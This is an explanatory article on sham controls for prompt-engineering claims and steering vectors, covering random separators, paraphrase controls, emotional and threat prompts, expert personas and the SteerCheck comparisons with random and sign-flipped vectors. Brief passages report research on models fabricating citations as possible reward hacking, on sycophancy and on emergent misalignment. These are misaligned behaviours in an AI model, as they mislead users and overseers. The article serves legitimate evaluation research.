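Searching helped a lot on the first four models, but random candidates worked about as well as those generated by a language model. On average, the best random strings came within 1% of OPRO's best prompts. They did less well against another optimiser, EvoPrompt, which averaged 77.1% on seven tasks with a different model, compared with 73.7% for the best random strings.

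The unselected strings are the sham control for "Answer:", because neither was chosen for its score on these tasks. "Answer:" scored 0.7 to 8.6 points higher than the unselected strings on all six models, so the ordinary human wording had a specific effect on average.

The best-known figure from this research, a 40% chance that a random separator beats "Answer:", seems to conflict with that, but it comes from only one task, sorting news stories by topic, on four models. It is roughly the p-value "Answer:" would get in a rank test on that task, which makes "Answer:" look like an ordinary draw from the random separators. The chance ranged from 14% for one kind of random text on Llama 2 Chat to 71% for another on GPT-2 XL.

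"Answer:" was sometimes a very weak baseline. With it, GPT-2 XL scored 7.2% on a six-label task, where random guessing would score about 17%. The model presumably kept choosing the same wrong label, and almost any change to the text might have stopped that.

Lu and colleagues also tested the famous phrase "Let's think step by step" on school maths problems with Mistral 7B. The model scored 38.3% with the phrase and an average of 37.8% with random strings. The prompt already included five worked examples, which may have limited how much the phrase could help. The best random string reached 47.3%, but this figure is unreliable. The scores for individual runs are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of only 64 questions, and they seem to have picked the best strings using those same questions.

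The large gains probably don't carry over to current models. Even in 2023, the best random string added about 12 points on GPT-2 Large but less than 2 on the two instruction-tuned models in the table. Romanou and colleagues found that the best and worst kinds of paraphrase differed by only 0.4 points on Claude Opus 4.5. The 2023 experiment also suited random strings, since most of the tasks only required the model to pick a label. Its lasting contribution is comparing an optimiser with an equally long random search.

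### Irrelevant prompts found by search

Irrelevant text can still make a large difference to some recent models. Batorski and colleagues used a language model to write system prompts unrelated to the task. For maths problems, they rejected any prompt that contained words such as "number", "equation" or "calculate". The remaining prompts were mostly eerie role-play and ritual.

The search began with 24 prompts, kept the best five, and had the language model write 24 new versions of them. It repeated the selection and rewriting twice more, for up to 96 candidates in all, then picked the winner using a separate set of questions. The table compares the winners' average accuracy on seven benchmarks with that of zero-shot chain of thought (a general instruction to reason step by step) and PromptWizard, an optimiser that writes prompts for the task.

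| Model | Chain of thought | Best of seven general prompts | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.9 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.8 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The irrelevant prompts scored highest only on the largest model, though they were close behind the leader on the other three. Each was the best of dozens of candidates, while the general prompts were used without any search, so the 13-point lead over chain of thought is partly due to this difference. Batorski and colleagues don't report how the unselected candidates scored, so we don't know how well a typical irrelevant prompt does.

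The low scores of the ordinary prompts also need explaining. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 27-billion-parameter model solved only 33% of the competition maths problems in MATH500. Recent models of that size usually solve most of them. Perhaps many answers were cut off or in the wrong format. If so, instructions to show restraint and end with a fixed last line could raise the score without helping the model to reason.

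In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) told GPT-5-mini that it was drunk or on one of three drugs and gave it 100 science questions. It got 45 right when sober and 10 when "drunk". But 60 of the drunk answers had no readable option letter, compared with 21 of the sober ones, and the marking program counted all of these as wrong. Among the readable answers, accuracy still fell sharply, from 57% to 25%, but much of the original gap came from the format. Testers should therefore report unreadable answers separately for the claimed prompt and for its random variants.

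### Does a random string that works contain something useful?

If a prompt performs only as well as a random string, its seller could object that the string contains a hidden active feature. The sham would then be another version of the treatment, like a supposedly irrelevant acupressure point that relieves pain.

The objection is a good one against the irrelevant prompts. Batorski and colleagues told the language model that wrote them to "subtly induce a disciplined response style" and to build in "latent mechanisms", such as allowing only one final utterance or steadily narrowing the attention of the model reading the prompt. Every prompt also had to tell that model to answer the user's question directly. These prompts are irrelevant in topic but contain instructions that might help with almost any test.

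In another experiment that supports this, they searched for irrelevant prompts that would make a model always choose option A. On graduate-level science questions, the 27-billion-parameter model chose A 99.7% of the time with these prompts, compared with 92.2% when they told it to pick the first answer. However, the suggested phrases for these prompts included "the initial path is the only path", which is effectively an instruction to pick the first answer. When the prompts were mostly gibberish, the model chose A only 57% of the time.

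Gibberish prompts were about as accurate as readable ones on the same model, scoring 55.2% against 54.4%. But the gibberish prompts also contained some short English instructions about answering directly and how to format the answer, and these may have produced most of the effect. Judging by the scores, this test probably had about 90 questions, too few to detect a difference of several points.

Lu and colleagues' strings are much harder to explain away, because nobody designed them. The best-performing strings included "GAME paced" for film reviews and "Alc messenger SYSTEM precipitation" for news stories. They also drew strings from a language model, with or without task examples, to test whether coherence or relevance helped. The best coherent strings beat the best strings of random tokens by only 0.5% in relative terms, and adding task examples gained another 0.3%.

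Random strings may share a useful feature with the claimed prompt, so it matters how often they have that feature by chance. If 40% of random strings have it, nobody needs a special technique to get it. If only one in 1,000 does, a technique that reliably produces it is useful, and the claimed prompt should pass a rank test. When many random variants match the claimed prompt, a shared feature may explain why they all work, but it doesn't show that the prompt is better than a random one.

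If 160 meaningless strings score very differently, the exact tokens matter a great deal even though their meaning doesn't, so a good random string doesn't show that wording is unimportant. The best strings also tended to work only in narrow conditions. Batorski and colleagues found that the maths prompt that gave OLMo 89.7% gave the smallest Qwen model 37.8%, compared with 53.2% for a prompt found for that model. A seller might therefore be right that a particular string works but wrong about why, and the buyer would need a new search for each model.

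### Paraphrase as a sham

When the disputed claim is about meaning, a paraphrase is a better sham than random text. Yang and colleagues found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. They used the same comparison to recheck published research on bias.

An earlier study had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence models' medical advice more than they influence human experts'. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "maybe", or added exclamations and words such as "really". The models then decided, for example, whether the patient should visit a clinic.

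With three questions, five measures of change and two models, this made 120 tests against paraphrase. Only five remained significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved the exclamations and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

Yang and colleagues had each paraphrase change about as many tokens as the edit it was compared with. This matters because larger paraphrases have larger effects. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. Without matching, a heavy paraphrase could hide a real effect of a one-word edit, and a light one could make a long edit seem to have an effect beyond that of rewording.

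A second sham added an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." Unlike a paraphrase, this leaves the original description intact, but it gives the model a new fact that could conceivably affect the advice.

The same method did find gender bias in the test with professors and nurses. Across 4,472 biographies, changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. Another reanalysis covered decisions such as whether to approve a person's application. Changing a demographic detail shifted the log-odds by as much as 1.0, but none of the 14 changes had an effect distinguishable from that of a paraphrase. That test had only 70 scenarios, so some of the failures to beat paraphrase may reflect small samples as well as a lack of bias.

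### Threats, tips and emotional appeals

People also recommend threatening a model, offering it money or telling it that the task is important. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested eight such additions on five models. The additions included an offer of a $1,000 tip and a threat to kick a puppy. The researchers used 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and ran each question 25 times per prompt.

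None of the prompts helped reliably. Of 80 comparisons with the standard prompt, 15 showed significant differences, when about four would be expected by chance, but some of the clearest differences were lower scores. An email that threatened to shut the model down lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which sometimes responded to the email and ignored the question.

The main exception was a prompt that cast the model as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment. It raised the score of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, by nearly 10 points on the engineering questions. This was the most notable gain among 80 comparisons, and the only control was the standard prompt with nothing added. The cancer story is only one part of a long prompt that also promises a billion dollars and tells the model to do the task fully. To learn whether the story mattered, a tester would need prompts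 of the same length with other stories.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Wharton experiment, compared two wordings of the same request by beginning questions to GPT-4o with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". With 100 runs per question, the wording changed accuracy on some questions by up to 60 points, in both directions, but the differences balanced out over the full set. Someone who tried only a few questions could easily have concluded that either politeness or rudeness works.

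Joshi and colleagues found that positive and negative emotional language in prompts produced almost exactly the same accuracy, 1.3 to 1.4 points below the 88.9% average for neutral prompts. This difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p ≈ 0.06). They then added a true sham, a distracting sentence without emotional content, and the results supported the idea that any irrelevant addition distracts the model slightly. Because they thought of this control after seeing the main result, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

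Research on emotional prompts should routinely include a sham control, an unemotional sentence of similar length. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a short emotional sentence to put before each question, with instructions not to change the question's facts or difficulty. That keeps the question the same, but the model still gets an extra sentence. Only the sham can separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of adding a sentence.

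A sham prompt may need to match the real prompt in the length of the answer it requests, rather than in its own length. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a test of whether asking for academic citations leads models to invent them. One group of prompts asks for at least two citations, and another asks for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Longer answers have more room for citations, so a comparison with the bare question would not have separated the effect of requesting citations from the effect of requesting a longer answer.

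### Expert personas

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) more thoroughly tested the advice to begin a prompt with "You are an expert in...". It gave nine open-weight models 27 sets of questions, 21,575 in all. The personas tested were experts in the right field, experts in the wrong field, and people with an irrelevant name or favourite colour.

Giving the model a fixed persona for each task, such as "an expert in biology", raised average scores slightly over no persona, but the gain was not significant. Personas with expertise in the wrong field serve as a sham control, and in most cases they did about as well as experts in the right field. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ranked fields as unrelated, related or matching, and found that each step closer to the task added 0.2 points on average. Experts in the matching field therefore scored about 0.4 points higher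 than experts in an unrelated one. This trend was statistically significant, but few users would notice a difference that small.

Much narrower expert personas produced significant gains. A language model read each question and wrote a persona to suit it, so a question about ancient Crete might get "an expert in Minoan civilization". Each step from broad to focused to niche added about 0.8 points. But part of the gain could come from the persona giving a hint about the question. The model that wrote the personas had 27 billion parameters, and some of the models that received them had only 2 or 3 billion. A stricter sham would mention the same topic without claiming expertise, for instance "This question is about Minoan civilization."

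Irrelevant personas lowered accuracy on average, and the worst drop was almost 30 points. That figure overstates the usual harm, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported the worst of 12 names or six colours for each task, just as keeping the best of 160 separators overstates the usual benefit. The average loss still matters for the choice of sham, because an expert persona that doesn't help can still beat "Your favorite color is green" if the colour lowers accuracy.

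Later research has also found mixed effects. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a study in which expert personas helped on tasks that depend on a model's alignment training but hurt its recall of facts. Its own experiments compare each persona with no persona on measures such as answer depth and instruction following. They can show the effect of adding a persona, but not whether a different persona would have had the same effect.

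### Elaborate instructions for writing code

Programmers share long prompts that tell a model how to work. One type is based on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their own theories. It tells the model to treat its program as a conjecture and look for the most severe test of it. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) preregistered a comparison of the full prompt with two shams. One kept the Popperian headings but removed the instructions under them. The other was general, non-Popperian programming advice of the same length.

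A small model with half a billion parameters made eight attempts at each of 164 programming problems. The table shows how often at least one attempt passed all the tests.

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No added prompt | 34.8% |
| General advice of equal length | 54.3% |
| Popperian headings only | 56.7% |
| Full Popperian prompt | 56.7% |

The full prompt produced a gain of 22 points over no prompt. The headings alone produced the same gain, and the general advice produced a gain of 19.5 points. This is one of the clearest examples of a large nonspecific effect from a prompt.

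The test could still have missed a modest specific effect. The model solved 12 problems with the full prompt that it missed with the headings, and 12 the other way around. The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore extends roughly 6 points in each direction. Scoring the best of eight attempts could also favor a prompt that makes the attempts more varied without making any single attempt better.

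İşcan repeated the comparison on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four versions scored between 95.1% and 96.9%, with the general advice slightly ahead. The model had so little room to improve that this result provides little evidence about whether the Popperian prompt would help with harder problems.

The prompt's wording may influence a judge more than it influences the code. A language model that graded answers for their substance gave 10 out of 20 points to an answer that contained only the Popperian labels. If İşcan had relied on that judge instead of running the programs, the prompt might have seemed to have a large specific effect.

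When a program fails, developers often show the model what went wrong and ask it to try again. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested this feedback in a similar way, replacing the error information with a placebo with the same layout but no useful content. On 40 problems that a small model had found especially hard, the model solved 10 with the real information and 12 with the placebo, with four attempts in each case.

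İşcan acknowledges that those numbers are too small to show that error information is useless, and larger models may make better use of it. The decision rule is still worth copying. A technique must beat first the ordinary baseline and then its placebo. If it beats only the baseline, İşcan attributes the gain to the form of the prompt.

### Current prompt optimisers

Researchers have mostly tested the optimisers that people use in 2026 against one another. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a popular one, which has a language model reflect on failed answers and rewrite the prompt. The experiments gave GEPA and MIPROv2 budgets that differed by no more than about 10%. This is a fair way to compare two optimisers, but most of the gains from both might come from the number of prompts they try.

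Beating a well-known optimiser can also mean very little if the optimiser's budget is too small. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, GEPA had 250 model calls per run and returned the original five-word prompt in 15 of 21 runs. At that budget, comparing a new method with GEPA is mostly the same as comparing it with no optimisation. With 1,000 calls, GEPA returned the original in only 5% of runs, and its average score rose by 4.8 points. The paper's proposed method averaged 65.9% over seven budgets, against 64.3% for the strongest rival and 61.0% for GEPA.

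Some recent designs do use random choice. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) includes two versions of its optimiser, one that selects candidate prompts at random and one that predicts which will do well. Comparing them isolates the value of the prediction. It doesn't show whether the optimiser writes better prompts than a random generator, because both versions choose from prompts the optimiser wrote.

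Lu and colleagues' experiment is still the most direct test of that question, but it used models that are now obsolete. Repeating it with GEPA or MIPROv2 would be fairly cheap. A tester could run the random search by having a language model write task instructions without seeing any scores.

### Prompts that do more than their shams

None of the popular formulas above clearly beat a closely matched sham by more than about a point. Some other prompt additions look more promising. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. The sham was a reminder of about the same length that asked only for a clear, properly formatted answer. The real reminder changed the model's internal activity more, and more consistently, than the sham did. This shows that the reminder's content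 affected the model's processing, though such changes don't necessarily improve its answers.

Worked examples are probably the strongest candidate. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that adding examples raised accuracy at sorting news stories by an average of 24 points across ten models. A longer prompt alone probably wouldn't produce gains that large.

Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length, but only to measure how far each version shifted the models' internal activations. According to the figures for individual models, random text produced between 11% and 79% of the shift that real examples produced. Models whose activations responded more to the content of the examples tended to gain more accuracy from them, but the correlation comes from only ten models and weakens noticeably when one of them is left out.

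Random text would also be a weak sham for accuracy, because examples show the model which labels to use and how to write them. Without examples, one model got 6.9% of the news stories right, whereas guessing among the seven categories would get about 14%. It may have been able to classify the stories but not to answer in the required form. Ovcharov suggests using the same examples with the wrong labels as a further control. These would show the format just as well as the real examples do, so any remaining advantage would come from the correct pairing of stories and labels.

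## Steering vectors against random directions

Steering vectors should be easier than prompts to test against random variants. A steering vector is a list of numbers, so a random one doesn't have to make sense as English, and a computer can generate thousands in a second. The hard part is deciding which random vectors make a fair comparison.

### How to build and apply a steering vector

Most of the experiments below use a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA), which starts from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Suppose an experimenter wants a vector against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each pair might be a question in which the user states a false belief, followed once by an answer that corrects the user and once by an answer that agrees. The model reads both texts, and the experimenter records its activations, h, at the same layer,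 usually at the last token. Subtracting and averaging gives the vector:

dᵢ = h(correcting text i) − h(agreeing text i)

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The subtraction removes what the two texts share, such as their topic, and the averaging evens out the quirks of individual pairs. While the model writes an answer, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + c·v

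The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the model the other way.

Anyone can change a steering vector's length by changing c, so a person who publishes one is claiming that its direction matters. The usual measure of how similar two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### Three kinds of sham vector

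Luo and colleagues compared a vector with three kinds of sham, which differ in how much of the original they keep.

The simplest sham vector is a random direction. The experimenter draws each component from a normal distribution and rescales the result, so that the sham matches the real vector only in length. In high dimensions, nearly all such directions are almost at right angles to the real vector. Their cosines with it have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, that is 0.014, which matches what Luo and colleagues measured. A random direction is therefore a weak sham, much as random tokens are for a prompt.

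A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly doesn't reflect this. The next sham is therefore a random mixture of the eight directions in which they vary most. It moves the activations in a way they often move anyway, but it is chosen without regard to sycophancy.

The closest sham uses the same pairs of texts as the real vector. For each pair, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "correcting" and "agreeing", which reverses the sign of dᵢ, and then averages as before. This keeps the texts, the model and the procedure the same, and is meant to remove only the information about which answer corrects and which agrees.

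### Equal length is not equal dose

Experimenters usually give random vectors the same length as the real one, but vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that tiny pushes along "sharp" directions cause large and erratic changes in behaviour, while pushes along "flat" ones have little effect. The sharp directions made up only 1 to 5% of a CAA vector's squared length. Removing them barely changed the vector's length or direction (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.97), but typically cut the curvature, a measure of how abruptly behaviour changes along the vector, to a quarter of its original value.

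*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. The experiment blocked a small set of directions in a model's activations during training, and the control blocked the same number of random directions. But k random directions out of 5,120 carry only about k/5,120 of the activations' squared length, and the chosen directions carried much more. Blocking the chosen directions could have had a bigger effect just because the model uses them more.

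Luo and colleagues instead matched the shams by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is a token's probability without steering and q its probability with steering, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q),

summed over all tokens. It is zero if steering changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. If two words were equally likely and steering made them 71% and 29% likely, the KL divergence would be about 0.1.

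For small pushes,

KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv,

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. Doubling the strength roughly quadruples the KL divergence. Matching the lengths of two vectors leaves vᵀFv free to differ, so one may disturb the output far more than the other. Matching the KL divergence removes that difference by letting c be larger for a vector to which the model is less sensitive.

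Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector, real or sham, until the average KL divergence it caused on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at the sycophancy scores, so they couldn't tune the strength to favour the real vector. The match holds only for the chosen prompts and this level of disturbance, but it comes much closer to an equal dose than matching the vectors' lengths does.

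### The SteerCheck results

The main experiment tested an anti-sycophancy vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B against 960 shams, 320 of each kind. The score is the log-odds of the model giving the correcting answer rather than the agreeing one. The real vector raised this score by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions, enough to turn even odds into odds of nearly 70 to 1.

| Sham | Shams at least as good as the real vector | Adjusted p | Shams with a cosine of 0.5 or more with the real vector |
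|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 8% |
| Sign-flipped pairs | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25% |

At the 0.01 threshold, the vector passed against random and subspace directions but narrowly failed against sign-flipped ones. Four sign-flipped vectors matched it. If only two had, the rank test would have given 3/321, or 0.0093, and the vector would have passed.

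Random directions raised the score by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. Subtracting this nonspecific effect leaves 3.11 that is specific to the real vector. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the average would be about zero if reversing a direction always reversed its effect. The average was positive, so disturbing this model at all seems to move it somewhat towards the correcting answer.

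### A sham that keeps the active ingredient

The four sign-flipped vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Random sign flips can produce such copies. If every pair gave the same difference d, the average after the flips would be a positive or negative multiple of d. Rescaling that average to the real vector's length would give either the real vector or its opposite, so about half the shams would be identical to the real vector.

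Actual pairs agree only partly. Luo and colleagues measure how far they agree with

A = RMS(dᵢ · u) / RMS(|dᵢ|),

where u is the real vector rescaled to length 1, and RMS is the root mean square over the pairs. A is 1 if all the differences lie along the real vector and near 0 if hardly any of their length does. It also approximately equals the standard deviation of the cosines between the sign-flipped vectors and the real one. For this vector A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, about 40 times as large as for random directions. Using more pairs doesn't help, because their number cancels out of the formula.

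The pattern held across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, with the standard deviation ranging from 0.44 to 0.92. At the top of that range, nearly half the shams had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector. All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models, so other models may differ.

The problem may be worst for vectors that steer reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a vector steers more reliably when the differences within its pairs point the same way. This agreement also makes a sign-flipped sham resemble the real vector.

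A vector's direction may therefore matter even if the vector fails the sign-flipped comparison. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines with any such result. Calculating them takes one line of algebra and no further model runs.

### How exact does the direction have to be?

Luo and colleagues knew each sham's cosine with the real vector and had measured its effect, so they could also check how the effect depends on direction. The table groups all 960 shams by cosine.

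| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The vector's direction matters, because vectors pointing the opposite way had the opposite effect. Yet vectors with a cosine of 0.3 to the real one, more than 70 degrees away from it, produced nearly three-quarters of its effect. These results support a seller's claim that a vector points in a useful direction, but not a claim that its exact numbers matter, since many other vectors work nearly as well.

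These figures cover one behaviour at one layer of one model. The three kinds of sham also differ in ways other than their cosines, which may explain some of the pattern.

### The worst cases and the positive controls

A good average can hide questions on which a vector backfires. Luo and colleagues therefore also required the vector to beat its shams on the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual effects, roughly the worst 5%. The real vector's seventh-lowest effect was −1.5, so it pushed the model substantially towards agreeing with the user on at least seven questions. The vector failed this test against all three kinds of sham, with adjusted p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. The p-value of 0.97 was against random directions, and it implies that about 310 of the 320 did at least as well as the real vector. That isn't so surprising, because random directions that barely help on average may also rarely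 backfire badly.

Nobody had checked how large an advantage this worst-case test could detect, so the vector's failure on it is weak evidence that the vector is no better than its shams. But the vector did backfire on some questions, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it, regardless of how the shams performed.

Luo and colleagues ran positive controls on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to find out whether any vector could pass the whole procedure. One vector was meant to make the model continue English text in French, an effect that is easy to recognise and should be strong and specific. It passed every test in both models, including the worst-case test, against 999 shams of each kind. A vector meant to make text less toxic, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes held under a check that allowed for a slight departure from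 exchangeability.

These positive controls show less about the main experiment than they seem to, because their sign-flipped shams followed a different rule. Exactly eight of every 16 pairs had their signs flipped, which cancels anything all the pairs have in common. These shams therefore probably kept less of the real vector than independent coin tosses would have, and a vector that beats them might still have failed against the main experiment's shams. Balanced flips could also be a simple fix for the leak, if someone confirms that they lower the cosines.

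A further check used artificial vectors with a known alignment to the direction that most increases the score. An artificial vector with the same alignment as the real one, 0.15, had an effect of 3.94 and did not count as detected, while one with an alignment of 0.20 had an effect of 4.27 and did. In the comparison with sign-flipped shams, an effect too small to pass could therefore be only slightly smaller than the strongest effects observed.

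### Why another test found almost no effect from shams

The results look much tidier in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), a larger study of four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer and then the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three general tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj fixed the resulting 109 settings before trying them on new questions.

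The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 14.4). The average was almost the same, 12.5 points, on the questions used to choose the settings, so the gain wasn't due to luck in the search. Raj then ran 20 shams of each of three kinds at every setting: random directions of equal length, random directions matched by KL divergence, and vectors built from the same pairs with shuffled labels, which is equivalent to flipping signs. Each kind of sham moved the probability by an average of less than half a point.

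Luo and colleagues found that a sign-flipped vector could beat the real one, and Raj found that such vectors have no effect on average. Both can be true because the effects of these vectors are spread evenly on both sides of zero. Individual vectors can have strong effects, but those that push towards the target behaviour cancel out those that push away from it.

Raj's results also show this spread. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its shams in 105 of 109 settings when the shams were random directions of equal length, and in 92 when they were random directions matched by KL divergence. When the shams came from shuffled labels, it did so in only 79 settings, including just 17 of 32 for Llama 3.1. In the other 30 settings, at least one shuffled vector must have come close to the real one or beaten it.

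Twenty draws are also too few to reliably find rare successes. In the SteerCheck experiment, 4 of 320 sign-flipped vectors, or 1.25%, matched the real one. If that is the true rate, a sample of 20 would contain none of them 78% of the time. Even a vector that beats all 20 can't get a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. Raj therefore treats the percentiles as descriptive, not as a significance test.

*GEMS* (2026) shows the same pattern with vectors meant to make certain groups of words more likely. The real vectors raised the probability of the target words in about 77% of cases. Random vectors did so in about 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, that 48% is an average over 18 conditions, which ranged from 10% to 76%. Someone who tested only the highest condition would have concluded that a random vector works as well as a real one.

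Raj's averages are good evidence that building vectors from correctly labelled pairs works better than building them from mislabelled ones. They are weaker evidence about whether any particular vector is special. To judge that, a buyer needs the vector's rank among many shams.

Raj's shams were also at a disadvantage because they ran at the layer that suited the real vector and, except for the KL-matched ones, at its strength. Kirtane and Huang found in their multilingual experiments that random vectors can do better when their settings are searched separately.

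### Random directions can change behaviour

Even a single random vector can have a noticeable effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model while it wrote stories, aiming to change the share of events that alter relationships between characters. They took their steering vector from a classifier trained to predict such events from the model's activations. For comparison, they used one random vector of the same length, at right angles to the first. Each condition had 100 stories.

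| Comparison, at the second-highest strength | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| With no steering | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |
| With the random direction | +23.7 points | −17.8 points |

The rows differ because the random direction lowered the share by 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 11.2), and by 7.8 points at double the strength. The real vector outperformed the random direction both in reducing and in increasing such events, so it had a specific effect. But comparing it only with no steering would have overstated the reduction by about a third and understated the increase.

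Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, so they could not tell whether steering in most random directions reduces these events or whether they happened to draw one that does. The persona experiment has the same weakness. It repeated the training three times with the same random directions, which shows how much results vary between training runs but not between random draws.

Random directions differ in how they affect a model's output. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 of them at each of several layers, and between 69% and 85% had no distinct effect on what the model wrote, while the rest did. Among directions taken from features the model had learned, only 21% to 26% had no distinct effect.

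Steering normally uses one fixed strength. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) used ten examples of each task to train a small add-on that sets the strength at each token based on the model's activations. They tested both methods with real vectors and with random directions on 11 tasks, such as solving maths problems step by step. The table gives average accuracy.

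| Model | Real vector, fixed strength | Random direction, fixed strength | Real vector, learned strength | Random direction, learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 22.9 | 58.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 | 32.0 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 24.7 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 35.6 | 88.0 | 65.6 |

Random directions of fixed strength scored less than half as high as real vectors in every model. They came much closer when the strength was learned, and on Qwen2.5 they outscored real vectors of fixed strength.

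Direction still mattered, since real vectors led by 12 to 22 points with learned strengths. But the random directions were no longer random treatments, because the add-on has thousands of trained numbers per layer and can use what it has learned about the task to set the timing and strength of the push. A fair test of a vector that comes with such an add-on therefore has to train the add-on for the random directions too, as Hsu and colleagues did. Otherwise, gains from the training could be mistaken for gains from the vector.

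*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Twenty random vectors caused large shifts in F1, a score that combines the share of cases a model detects with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. For one model, the results from all three chosen vectors fell within or near the range of the random ones. Any steering vector can make a model diagnose pneumonia more often. If the model had been diagnosing it too rarely, its F1 will rise even though it is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

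### A specific effect can still be the wrong one

A steering vector can beat every random direction and still control something other than what it is named for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether some behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. In these questions, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers then kept the vectors fixed and changed what each letter stood for.

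Under all five new assignments, the vectors pushed the models more towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning. After subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length, the push towards the old letter was 3.0 to 4.1 on a log scale, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. With a different set of moral judgements, however, the vectors pushed the models towards the intended meaning instead of the old letter.

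None of the shams described so far would have detected this, because a random direction contains neither the letter nor the meaning, and swapping the labels of a pair swaps both together. The remedy is to change the letters, as Gao and colleagues did.

The anti-sycophancy vector may have a similar flaw, because in its training pairs every correcting answer began with "No" and every agreeing answer with "Yes". In a later test, Luo and colleagues used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong about the fact and one in which the user was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vectors always raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, but in three of the four combinations they also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right. A vector that simply makes a model contradict people would have both effects.

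Raj's vectors had drawbacks that the sham comparison doesn't measure. Settings chosen to lose no more than 3 points on the three general tests lowered accuracy on school maths problems by an average of 10 points, though this was measured on only 64 questions. When the models wrote free text, the sycophancy vectors still worked in both directions, but the hallucination vectors increased made-up content whether Raj added or subtracted them.

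### What a seller would have to supply

To run the full test on a steering vector, a buyer needs several things from the seller:

- **The vector and its settings.** These include the layer, the tokens to which it applies and the strength. They are enough for a comparison with random directions, provided the buyer can change the model's activations, which usually requires a copy of its weights.
- **An agreed set of neutral prompts.** The buyer uses these to match the KL divergence of the shams. They should have nothing to do with the behaviour the vector is supposed to change.
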